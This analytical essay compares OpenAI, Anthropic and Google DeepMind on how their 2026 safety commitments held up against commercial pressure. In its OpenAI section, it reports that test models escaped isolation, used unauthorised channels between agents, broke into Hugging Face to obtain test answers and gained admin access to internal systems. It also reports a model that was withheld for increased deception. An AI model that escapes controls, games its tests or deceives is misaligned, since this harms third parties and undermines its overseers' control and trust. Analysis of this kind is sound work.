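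But reports of the delay were three months old by then, and the reasons were financial. Drawing on the New York Times, The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* reported in June that OpenAI was leaning towards going public in 2027 because Altman insisted on a trillion-dollar valuation and advisers were worried about unsettled markets. In August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027*.

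A careless company in the same financial position would probably have delayed its IPO too, so the likelihood ratio for this delay is close to 1. Altman may still have been sincere. If public fear of AI also put buyers off, safety and price were partly the same reason for waiting. Private investors were hesitant. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to at most $20 billion because demand fell short.

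### The Hugging Face incident

The training pauses of 2026 are better evidence, because they held up the work that OpenAI's growth depends on.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. The models were supposed to work in isolation, but they got around the controls, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find the answers to their test. They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research systems. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never meant to release.

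OpenAI missed early signs of the Hugging Face break-in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams noticed in late May that AI agents were exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel and reaching the internet. The people who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how significant this was. They repaired the damaged system, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't work out that its own models were responsible until 20 July.

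OpenAI disclosed this the next day, but in little detail. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted the two companies' accounts, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions. OpenAI promised a full technical report and published one on 26 August. It also let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate why the models had behaved this way and publish their own findings. OpenAI would have had little reason to allow this if it cared only about its image.

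Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The pause was partial. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week stop to reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn by trial and reward, for the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer. Smaller training runs and sales of existing models continued.

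OpenAI also began to monitor far more of its models' activity during training and testing. It estimated that this took extra computing power equal to about 20% of the computing being monitored. The 2023 pledge was also for 20%, but unlike the pledged amount, the computing used for monitoring rises as OpenAI trains and tests more. Outsiders still cannot check the estimate.

### Astra and the promise to halt

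On 7 August, while still dealing with the incident, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. The company had promised to halt development in that case.

OpenAI came close to halting work on Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said it was pausing work that did not yet meet stricter security rules, but work that met them could continue. This fits the framework only if the new rules were the safeguards OpenAI had promised to specify. In 2025, the company had expected to update the framework before any model reached this point, but it was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

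OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. Four days later, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release. The process took 25 days. OpenAI wrote the standard, did much of the testing and made the decision.

Even so, the company followed its rules more closely than a cynic would have predicted. It gave its most valuable new model its highest risk rating, though it could have found reasons to rate it only High. It didn't invoke the clause about competitors in its posts on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier lab had previously committed to slowing one of its models over cyber risks.

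OpenAI stopped work again in the autumn. After a research model in training got limited access to the internet on 20 September, the company halted training and testing of its strongest models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that on 28 September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done poorly on alignment tests and shown more deception than before. It released a separate model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the next day. The cancellation is probably the best single piece of evidence in OpenAI's favour, because the company gave up a flagship product over its own test results when nothing had gone wrong with the model in public.

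### The staff who left

David Robinson, who had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, resigned a few days later. In an essay for The Atlantic, Robinson called OpenAI's culture broken and objected to the company's habit of releasing systems, finding the problems and then strengthening the safeguards. Robinson argued that this approach makes periodic failures inevitable and that the failures get worse as models become more capable.

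OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* adds that OpenAI promised more work with outside evaluators and faster detection of bad behaviour during training. The claim about pausing was true, as the previous ten weeks had shown, but it doesn't address Robinson's main complaint. OpenAI had imposed its strictest security rules only after its models had broken into another company, and the missed warning in May was the kind of failure Robinson described.

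The head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, had already left that summer, as had the ethics chief and the chief futurist. OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders can't tell whether those dismissals were related to safety. They can learn more from the departure of Robinson, who knew the safety process from the inside, gave up a senior job and explained why.

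### The argument that only profit-maximisers stay at the frontier

By 2024 critics of the labs had a general argument that predicted much of this record. It has three premises.

1. Work at the frontier needs vast amounts of capital. Even a lab that exists for the sake of safety has to stay there, because it needs to study the most capable models and attract good researchers.
2. Only giant technology companies and large investors can supply the capital, and they want profit. They won't spend billions on a model that a lab might shelve for altruistic reasons when they could fund a less scrupulous competitor.
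3. A lab's internal rules have no outside enforcer. Its leaders can drop them at will, so the rules last only while they are cheap.

The critics concluded that people should treat the labs as ordinary profit-maximising companies, whatever their legal form, and should look to governments for safety.

OpenAI's finances bear out the first premise. No charity could have paid for $34 billion of spending in one year.

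The second claim is about half right. Microsoft's part in Altman's return and SoftBank's condition show that funders have power over the company. But funders have accepted years of losses, so they seem to want growth and a high share price later on. That leaves managers some freedom, especially just after raising $122 billion. Funders also didn't get everything they wanted from the restructuring, because two state officials prevented it.

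The third premise fits the evidence worst, and the 20% pledge is the clearest problem for it. The pledge took a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power every year as the total grew. In the invented example above, even the more generous reading of the pledge would have taken only 2.5% of the company's capacity by the fourth year. If rules last while following them takes few resources, OpenAI should have kept this one. Chips were scarce in 2024 and other teams wanted them, but a company that could find the money for everything else could have found the chips for this. The need for capital doesn't explain its leaders' choice.

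In 2026, OpenAI stopped training twice and cancelled a flagship release, even though it was losing money, preparing to list its shares and, by the reported figures, growing more slowly than Anthropic. It wrote that the new security standards alone had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". These events count against the argument that commercial pressure weakens a lab's safety rules, which implies that OpenAI's rules should have been at their weakest then.

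A defender of the argument can reply that the pauses were good business. Models that break into other companies' systems expose their maker to lawsuits, angry customers and new laws. The critics accepted that safe products are often the most profitable, and Astra may be an example, since businesses will pay more for a model that stays within its instructions. In a test based on the July incident and run without the usual safeguards, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack off-limits systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

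This reply has some merit, but if every rule that a lab drops is assumed to have hurt its profits too much, and every rule that it keeps is assumed to hurt them little, no evidence could count against the premise. To test it, someone would have to say beforehand how large a sacrifice a profit-maximiser would refuse to make. Two weeks, 11 days and one cancelled model are probably below that limit, while a year without a new model would be well above it.

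### What conduct and incentives led observers to expect

OpenAI's conduct in 2023 led observers to expect that it would give up money for safety. It had a board that could fire the chief executive, a framework for dangerous models, and a pledge that many people took to mean a fifth of its computing power would go to safety.

Critics in 2024 expected OpenAI's safety promises to weaken as its business grew, because of the company's incentives. They guessed that it was preparing for a share listing that would eliminate what remained of its safety-minded structure.

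Until the end of 2025, OpenAI's incentives were a better guide to its conduct than its safety pledges. The board that fired Sam Altman in 2023 reinstated him within days, OpenAI closed its superalignment team without giving it the computing power it had promised, and its new framework let it lower its safeguards if a rival's were weaker. The prediction about a stock market listing was right, and the one about OpenAI's structure was half right, since the nonprofit still appoints the directors.

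In 2026, neither OpenAI's commercial incentives nor its safety framework was a good guide to its conduct on its own. Its incentives would not have led anyone to predict that it would rate its own model Critical or cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. Anyone relying on the framework would have expected a full halt, and updated rules before a Critical model existed. It is now reasonable to expect OpenAI to pause for a few weeks when its tests or its models' behavior causes serious alarm. But it has never had to pause long enough for Anthropic to take its customers, and its incentives still deserve more weight than its promises in predicting whether it would.

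## Anthropic: a dropped promise to pause and a refused military contract

In the last week of February 2026, Anthropic made two decisions that are hard to reconcile. On Tuesday it dropped its promise to stop training models if its safeguards fell behind. On Thursday its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the US military's terms for using Claude, despite government threats to punish the company. In April, Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general sale.

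These decisions reveal Anthropic's priorities only if a company that cared about nothing but profit would have decided differently.

### The promise of 2023

Anthropic was the first frontier lab to publish a safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 19 September 2023. The policy covered catastrophes that an AI model directly causes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

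Anthropic defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each requiring stricter safeguards than the one below. It borrowed the idea from the US government's safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It put its models at ASL-2, which meant they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but weren't yet much use to an attacker. An ASL-3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show a low-level ability to act on its own. Anthropic had not worked out the rules for ASL-4 but promised to do so before it trained an ASL-3 model.

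It also promised to test a model for the next level's abilities each time its effective computing power had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. (Effective computing power counts better training methods as well as more chips.) The tests were meant to give a warning while a model still needed about six times as much effective computing power to become dangerous. Training could run past the warning point by a factor of four at most before the next test, so the model would still be short of the danger point. If a model set off a warning before the next level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training until they were, unless closer analysis showed that the test had been too strict.

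Anthropic also promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause". In a footnote about measuring risk, it stated that its models posing a catastrophic risk would not be acceptable even if other companies' models did too. The policy allowed the company to loosen its rules substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

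Anthropic advertised its promise to pause. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company's response to the British government's proposals, called the promise perhaps "the most notable aspect" of a policy the company was adopting unilaterally.

The second version, in October 2024, made the exception much wider. If another developer reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because its models would then add little to the risk. It would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by calling the original a "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

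### What replaced it

Amodei and the board unanimously approved version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. The policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's own commitments are fairly modest. It will keep its ASL-3 protections, publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and set nonbinding public safety goals. Security strong enough to keep out government hackers is now only a recommendation to the industry.

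The company still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. It defines these roughly as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe or no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make that argument and Anthropic can't yet match them.

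Neither promise applies when several labs are closely matched and at least one is careless. A lab that paused would lose the most in that situation, and Amodei himself says American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause was a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer stopped while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Futurism reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

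In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) added that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. The US federal government had also turned away from regulation. Some of the higher safeguards looked impossible for one company to provide, and the research organisation RAND had described the most demanding of its security standards as "currently not possible".

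Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, said more about the timing. He had helped the research group METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) wrote that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the expected safeguards ready by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or putting security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar. Anthropic therefore dropped the promise at about the time it could see that keeping it would soon be very expensive.

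The policy had worked while it was manageable to follow. Karnofsky believes that without something like it, Anthropic would not have made its models as hard to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. The company says it met the ASL-3 standard at reasonable cost. Critics of OpenAI claim that a lab's internal rules last only while they are easy to follow, and Anthropic's experience with this policy fits that claim better than much of OpenAI's own record does.

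The collective action argument is serious, and Williams and Freund, writing for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, largely accept it in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. But they point out that a pause would have been a credible signal that the risks were serious, and might have pushed governments to solve the problem. Karnofsky, by contrast, thinks that as long as nobody can prove a model is dangerous, most people would treat a lab that stopped alone as raising a false alarm.

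Williams and Freund also argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for it. Their first reaction was negative, but they still concluded that admitting the constraint was better than leaving in place a promise the company would not keep.

### Whether people had relied on the promise

In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, aysja objected that Anthropic had broken a meaningful promise. Aysja wrote that many people had been relying on it and had made career decisions because of it. Another commenter recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had said that the policy bound them to the mast. The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him up so that he couldn't give in to the Sirens.

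Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. He guessed there was some truth in the claims about people's plans, but was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who had promised what and who had acted on it. He also wrote that the policy had always contained language about revising key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. That description fits the second version of the policy much better than the first, where the example was a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe.

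So the charge that Anthropic broke a promise is stronger than the charge that people relied on it. Anthropic used the word "unilateral", so a reader in 2023 had good reason to think the promise was unilateral. Nobody has shown how many people changed jobs because of it. But Anthropic's chief executive argues that responsible practices attract staff, so the company can't easily maintain that its most prominent promise attracted nobody.

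The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it needed to break the old rules, but still thinks the company should lose trust over it. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should hold the company accountable anyway.

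A purely commercial company would also have dropped the promise, though probably with less publicity. It could have kept the wording and later used the broad exception from 2024 or, as Anthropic itself pointed out, defined the higher safety levels so that compliance was easy. Anthropic chose to explain its decision and accept the bad press. This is some evidence of honesty, but it doesn't make the company's remaining promises any more binding.

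### The Pentagon's terms

Claude was already an important military tool when the dispute began. According to Amodei's *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic was the first frontier lab to put its models on the government's classified networks. The military used them for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, among other things.

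The contracts had never included mass surveillance inside the United States or fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human. Anthropic excluded both uses through its contract terms and safeguards in the models, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). The Pentagon wanted both limits removed so that it could use Claude "for any lawful purpose".

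It threatened to remove Claude from its systems, to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to take out the safeguards, and to label the company a supply chain risk. Amodei wrote that no American company had ever received that label. He also observed that the last two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was essential to national security and the other that Anthropic endangered it.

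Amodei refused on 26 February, a day before the deadline. Anthropic remained in the talks but thought the Pentagon's latest wording made "virtually no progress" on either use, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026).

Amodei's refusal was narrow. He supported the partly autonomous weapons that armies use in Ukraine, and thought fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence. But he objected that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and he had offered to help the Pentagon with research to improve their reliability. He objected to mass surveillance on principle, even where the law allows it. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said on social media the same day that the military had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons without human involvement,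 DW reported. If that was true, the two sides were mainly arguing over who sets the limits.

The government carried out part of its threat by labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk and starting to remove Claude from the military's systems. Anthropic challenged this in two courts. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that a judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington, ruling on a separate legal basis for the label, sided with the Pentagon two to one. The Pentagon can therefore stop contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work, but the rest of the government can still use it.

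The refusal didn't stop Anthropic's growth. The company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, against $4.6 billion in all of 2025. But it's fairer to judge the sacrifice by what Amodei seemed likely to lose when he made the decision. He was defying a government that had just threatened to take control of his product's design, and that could make Claude awkward to use for every large company with defence work.

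A purely commercial company would almost certainly have signed. The Pentagon was saying it had no interest in the two uses, so signing would have changed little in the short run. Anthropic did have a commercial reason to refuse, because researchers who are hard to replace might have quit over surveillance and some customers might have left, but few companies would start a fight with their own government for that reason. The refusal is probably the best evidence that Anthropic's leaders will risk a great deal of money for a principle. It is weaker evidence that they would stop building a dangerous model, since turning away a customer doesn't put a lab behind its rivals in research.

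People on both sides of the argument can find fault with Anthropic's military work. Opponents of using AI in war can object that Anthropic wanted to keep nearly all of this business. Amodei wrote that, as far as the company knew, the two exceptions had not held up the military's use of its models. In the September ruling, Judge Gregory Katsas made the opposite complaint, that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude so that it wouldn't do work the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. The majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions, but held that the label depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

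### Holding back Mythos

Anthropic had models of the Mythos class in February 2026 but did not put them on general sale until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Until then, it offered them only to a limited group of partners for defensive work. These dates come from a public reply by Amodei that thezvi reproduced. He thinks the company probably gave up much of a several-month lead, and that many companies used the time to secure their systems.

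The actual sacrifice was less than four months, because a lab always needs some weeks to test a model and prepare it for sale. A lab that is well ahead also loses less business by waiting, since customers can't get anything as good elsewhere.

Anthropic may have had other motives too. It would have faced lawsuits and new laws if criminals had used its model for a wave of break-ins. Calling a model too dangerous to sell also attracts a lot of attention. And Anthropic may have lacked the computing power to serve a large new model to everyone, since it signed several very large computing contracts between April and October.

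A purely commercial company would therefore also have delayed, but probably for less time, and it would have tried to sell the model to more than a small group of partners.

No written rule seems to have required the delay. The thresholds in version 3.0 concern chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, and Williams and Freund noted that Anthropic had removed its references to cyber operations. Less than two months after giving up its pause commitment, the company held back its best model over a danger that its new policy didn't list. Its leaders' judgement led to some of the caution that people had expected from the promise. That is encouraging, but outsiders will find it hard to rely on, because they can't know in advance what the leaders will decide.

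### Revenue and computing contracts

The money at stake for Anthropic has grown quickly. Its October 2026 prospectus put third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, according to thezvi's close reading. Anthropic also warned investors in the prospectus that revenue won't keep growing at comparable rates. The company had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of the year, but $72 billion of that was an accounting charge caused by its own rise in value. Its ordinary operations made a profit in the second quarter.

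The largest commitments are for computing power. The amounts for SpaceX and Amazon come from the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, and those for Google and Microsoft come from thezvi.

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | The supplier's own interest in AI labs |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Owns xAI |
| Google | $111 billion | Owns Google DeepMind and holds shares in Anthropic |
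| Amazon | At least $110 billion, to April 2036 | Holds shares in Anthropic |
| Microsoft | $31 billion | Holds more than a quarter of OpenAI |

Three of the four suppliers own a competing lab or a large part of one. Anthropic has to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft "regardless of actual usage", so it would still owe the money if a pause left the chips idle. The SpaceX contract will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expected to happen in December 2026. That comes to $9.3 billion a quarter, or 55% of third-quarter revenue.

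In 2023 Anthropic promised to arrange its finances so that it could pause. A rough calculation suggests that it could still afford to. The Wall Street Journal put its cloud computing agreements at about $450 billion over seven to ten years, an average of $45 billion to $64 billion a year. Its third-quarter revenue was about $67 billion at an annual rate. If Anthropic stopped training, kept selling its existing models and lost half of that revenue to rivals, its computing bills would exceed its revenue by $11 billion to $31 billion a year. Its cash and short-term investments of about $131 billion would cover that gap for at least four years.

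This leaves out salaries and other costs, and the bills are largest in the early years. thezvi, counting more broadly, puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion, so the money could run out much sooner. But a pause of several months would not bankrupt the company. Anthropic would lose growth, some of its share price and its place at the frontier, and those losses are the main commercial pressure on it.

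### Control by the founders and the Trust

Public shareholders can't do much to make Anthropic hurry. The seven co-founders' holding company owns one share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The five trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect a majority of the board. The founders' control starts to expire if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 consecutive days, and the share disappears after a 450-day transition.

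The Trust is weaker than its power over the board suggests. In thezvi's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule it, and it seems to be set up for good corporate governance, with no particular expertise in AI safety. When Anthropic dropped the pause commitment, its policy required the board only to consult the Trust.

Version 3 did give the trustees one specific power, since they and the board must approve a risk report if Anthropic's decision to go ahead relies partly on the argument that its model adds little to existing risk. That is the argument a lab under competitive pressure is most likely to use, so the power could matter a good deal if the trustees are willing to say no.

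This structure would protect the founders' decision to slow down if they made one, but it would do much less to stop them from racing. They have a great deal of money at stake, and a commenter on Karnofsky's post complained that hardly anyone had mentioned this. The commenter wrote that Amodei would become a billionaire when the company listed its shares, and so would Karnofsky, by marriage. The suppliers can influence the company through their contracts, so they don't need votes.

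### What investors learned about safety

Much of the prospectus's long list of risks concerns what might happen if safety fails. Anthropic warned that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, CBS News reported. The company also warned that a catastrophic incident might do more damage than any insurer would cover.

Investors learned less about what safety might cost them. Anthropic described its approach to AI risk as different from a typical company's, but thezvi thinks it played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. It treated slowing down as something for the whole industry. It also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it couldn't use its models to build better ones. David Hsu, who teaches at the Wharton School, told CBS News that the company was asking investors to fund a race "while acknowledging that capability could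 outpace safety".

Shareholders can sue a company that hides its plans from them. If the founders firmly intended to give up a large part of the profits for safety, their lawyers would have wanted a prominent warning. The lack of a prominent warning is therefore mild evidence that they have no such plan, although they may have wanted the company to look normal to buyers.

### Nathan Calvin's list and Dario Amodei's answer

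In the autumn of 2026, after a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked, the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin listed nine things that made the company look like any other in the race. Amodei answered with a list of sacrifices the company had made for safety in the past year. Both lists are more informative when sorted by what Anthropic gave up at the time for each act and by what else could explain it.

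| Amodei's examples | Cost at the time | Other possible motives |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | Potentially very high | Loyalty of staff and customers |
| Holding back Mythos | High: part of its lead | Fear of blame, publicity, perhaps scarce computing power |
| Strict filters on biology questions | High and continuing | Fear of lawsuits, though rivals face the same risk |
| Refusing Chinese-controlled customers | Several hundred million dollars | Favour in Washington |
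| A 5% stock contribution to a public benefit fund | High on paper | Goodwill before the share listing |
| Supporting limits on chip exports to China | Trouble with industry partners | The limits hold back Chinese rivals |
| Supporting SB 53, California's AI safety law | Political risk, little money | The law requires much that Anthropic already did |
| Urging the government to take the power to block releases | Political attacks, little money | The power would bind rivals too |
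| Long reports about its models | Staff time | Publicity and legal duties |

Anthropic's biology filters deserve more attention than they usually get, because they are a sign of caution that a careless lab would find hard to fake. Amodei admits that they block many harmless questions, that biologists joke about them, and that competitors advertise their own looser rules. These drawbacks continue every day, outsiders can check the filters by using the product, and competitors who filter less face similar legal risks.

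For Calvin's examples, the question in the last column should instead be whether a lab that put safety first could also have had a reason to do the same thing.

| Calvin's examples | Cost at the time | Could a safety-minded lab have had a reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Computing deals worth $500 billion | Very high, as an investment | Yes, if it thinks it must stay at the frontier |
| A team to design its own chips | High, as an investment | Yes, for the same reason |
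| Large amounts of computing power for speeding up AI research | High, as an investment | Perhaps, but this work is itself a source of risk |
| Dropping the pause commitment | Trust and bad headlines | Yes, the collective action problem |
| Claude leading 26% of AI development tasks | Little, since it saves labour | Perhaps, with the same added risk |
| A second, weaker framework for legal compliance | Little | Yes, flexibility |
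| A letter to Congress that played down hacking by Claude | None until people objected | Hard to find one |
| The comment "you can't do safety from second place" | None | Yes, it restates the company's strategy |
| A draft bill that would override many state AI laws | None until it leaked | Partly, since it also contained useful rules |

Amodei dismissed the chips, the computing deals and the automated research as ordinary business. He is roughly right as far as the company's intentions are concerned, because a careful lab that believed in staying at the frontier would be about as likely to do these things as a careless one. They still matter for judging whether Anthropic makes the world safer, because they help AI advance faster.

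The letter and the bill are stronger evidence. In the letter, Anthropic blamed incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders on a "misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and it later walked this back. The bill would have made it very hard for the federal government to block a company's models. Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the letter, the bill and the comment about second place better. If the company were making honest mistakes, some would probably go against its own interests, and these favored them. But Calvin was collecting examples against Anthropic, so he had no reason to include mistakes that hurt the company.

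Amodei believes his list far outweighs Calvin's. In thezvi's view, the costs were real, but in several cases other considerations had forced Anthropic to act as it did.

A reader can accept both lists because they mostly cover different things. Amodei's examples concern who may use a model, when it goes on sale and what the public learns about it, and none of them slowed the development of a new model. Calvin's mostly concern how fast Anthropic builds its next model and which rules could stop it.

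### What observers expected of Anthropic

Anthropic's conduct in 2023 led observers to expect it to stop training if its safeguards fell behind, even if nobody else stopped. They could also expect it to turn down money when a customer wanted something it considered wrong.

Anthropic's incentives suggested that it would drop its promise to pause once keeping it became expensive. In 2023, in its first post about policies with such promises, METR warned that careful developers might slow down while careless ones went ahead, and suggested wording that would let a company continue in that case. The same incentives suggested that Anthropic would make a deal with the Pentagon and release Mythos early.

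Someone judging Anthropic by its incentives would have expected it to drop its promise to pause, but not to refuse the Pentagon contract. They would have been partly wrong about Mythos, which Anthropic held back for longer than a profit-seeking company probably would have, though it did so while ahead of its competitors.

The difference seems to be what each decision put at risk. Refusing the Pentagon and delaying Mythos could cost Anthropic a lot of revenue, but it could keep building better models in the meantime. If it had paused unilaterally, it would have lost its place at the frontier. Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe they need that place to make AI safer, and their investors want them to keep it for the money. On this question, the company's beliefs and incentives are both reasons not to pause, so good intentions are no reason to expect a different decision.

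Observers can therefore reasonably expect Anthropic to refuse some customers, accept annoying safeguards, and hold back a model for a few months when it has a lead, but they have no example of it stopping development while a rival was ahead.

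## Google DeepMind: a lab inside a profitable company

OpenAI and Anthropic depend on investors to pay for much of what they plan to build. Google DeepMind gets its money from Google, which bought DeepMind in 2014 and earns most of its revenue from advertising. Linch wrote in 2024 that an AI lab inside a large technology company was in a better position for safety, and DeepMind was the obvious example. Its record is a good test of whether funding from a profitable parent company makes a lab more careful.

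### The argument for a rich parent

Linch made the argument in a few sentences, and other people have added to it. It contains five claims, and each could be true without the others:

- AI is one source of income among many, so the parent company can afford to delay a model.
- Employees hold the parent's stock, so their pay depends less on AI.
- A large technology company is better at protecting its secrets.
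- It has more to lose from breaking the law, so it is more likely to comply.
- The lab doesn't have to court outside investors.

In 2025 similar reasoning led simeon_c, a LessWrong commenter who had earlier created the AI risk organisation SaferAI, to trust Google DeepMind slightly more than Anthropic on safety. The comment came in a discussion of Anthropic's security on *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, where Greenblatt had complained that Anthropic relaxed a requirement about theft by its own employees about a week before announcing the protections under discussion. Another commenter there thought the integrity of Anthropic's staff was weaker than the financial forces acting on it.

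simeon_c thinks people pay too much attention to what lab leaders ultimately want. During a race, it matters more whether a leader will give up power for the sake of safety. simeon_c judged Anthropic harshly on this, partly because of its focus on automating AI research. A big corporation seemed less likely to seek a decisive lead that way, and more likely to comply with regulation. Google also had all the computing power, money and talent it needed, so simeon_c expected that its incentives would not get any worse.

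The comment also praised DeepMind's conduct, citing chief executive Demis Hassabis's consistent warnings about AI risk and Google's expansion of its safety research. But simeon_c argues elsewhere that lab leaders readily support good safety research because they don't have to give up any power to do so. If so, the 300-odd responsibility and safety papers reported in Google's *AI Responsibility Update* (2025) are weak evidence of what the company would do when safety and power conflict.

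### Alphabet's finances in 2026

The accounts of Google's parent, Alphabet, provide a check on the expectation that Google's incentives would not get worse. In the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet's free cash flow, the cash left from running its business after paying for buildings and equipment, was negative for the first time in its 22 years as a public company. According to CNA's *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026), the shortfall then grew from $5.9 billion to $9.1 billion. The figures below come from IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss, Ad Slowdown* (2026) and Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026).

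| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $102.4 billion | $127.6 billion |
| Revenue from search and related products | $56.6 billion | $63.4 billion |
| Revenue from cloud computing | $15.2 billion | $30.7 billion |
| Capital spending | about $24 billion | $51.4 billion |
| Free cash flow | $24.6 billion | -$9.1 billion |

Alphabet's free cash flow was negative in the latest quarter, and it would have been -$3.9 billion even without a $5.2 billion payment for an old European fine. The company expects capital spending of $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026 and significantly more in 2027. Analysts expect free cash flow to stay negative until the quarter that ends in September 2027.

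So simeon_c was wrong about the direction. Within about a year, Alphabet went from generating large amounts of spare cash to selling bonds and shares while it built data centres. It still ended the quarter with $265.1 billion in cash and securities, enough to cover a shortfall of that size for about seven years.

If DeepMind paused a large training run, Google might even benefit, because it could rent the chips to its cloud customers, who have already signed contracts for $561 billion of future business. Alphabet has begun to use other companies' data centres as well as its own, so it could easily use the spare capacity. Anthropic, which has promised Google $111 billion, would have to keep paying for idle chips if it paused. *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic* describes a related weakness of renting, which is that a supplier could start a competing lab and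 stop renting out most of its computers.

Google can therefore afford to delay a model for much longer than OpenAI or Anthropic can.

### AI and the search business

Alphabet's income still fits Linch's description of AI as one source of revenue among many. Advertising brought in $82 billion in the third quarter, or 64% of revenue. Cloud computing brought in 24%, some of it from ordinary storage and software.

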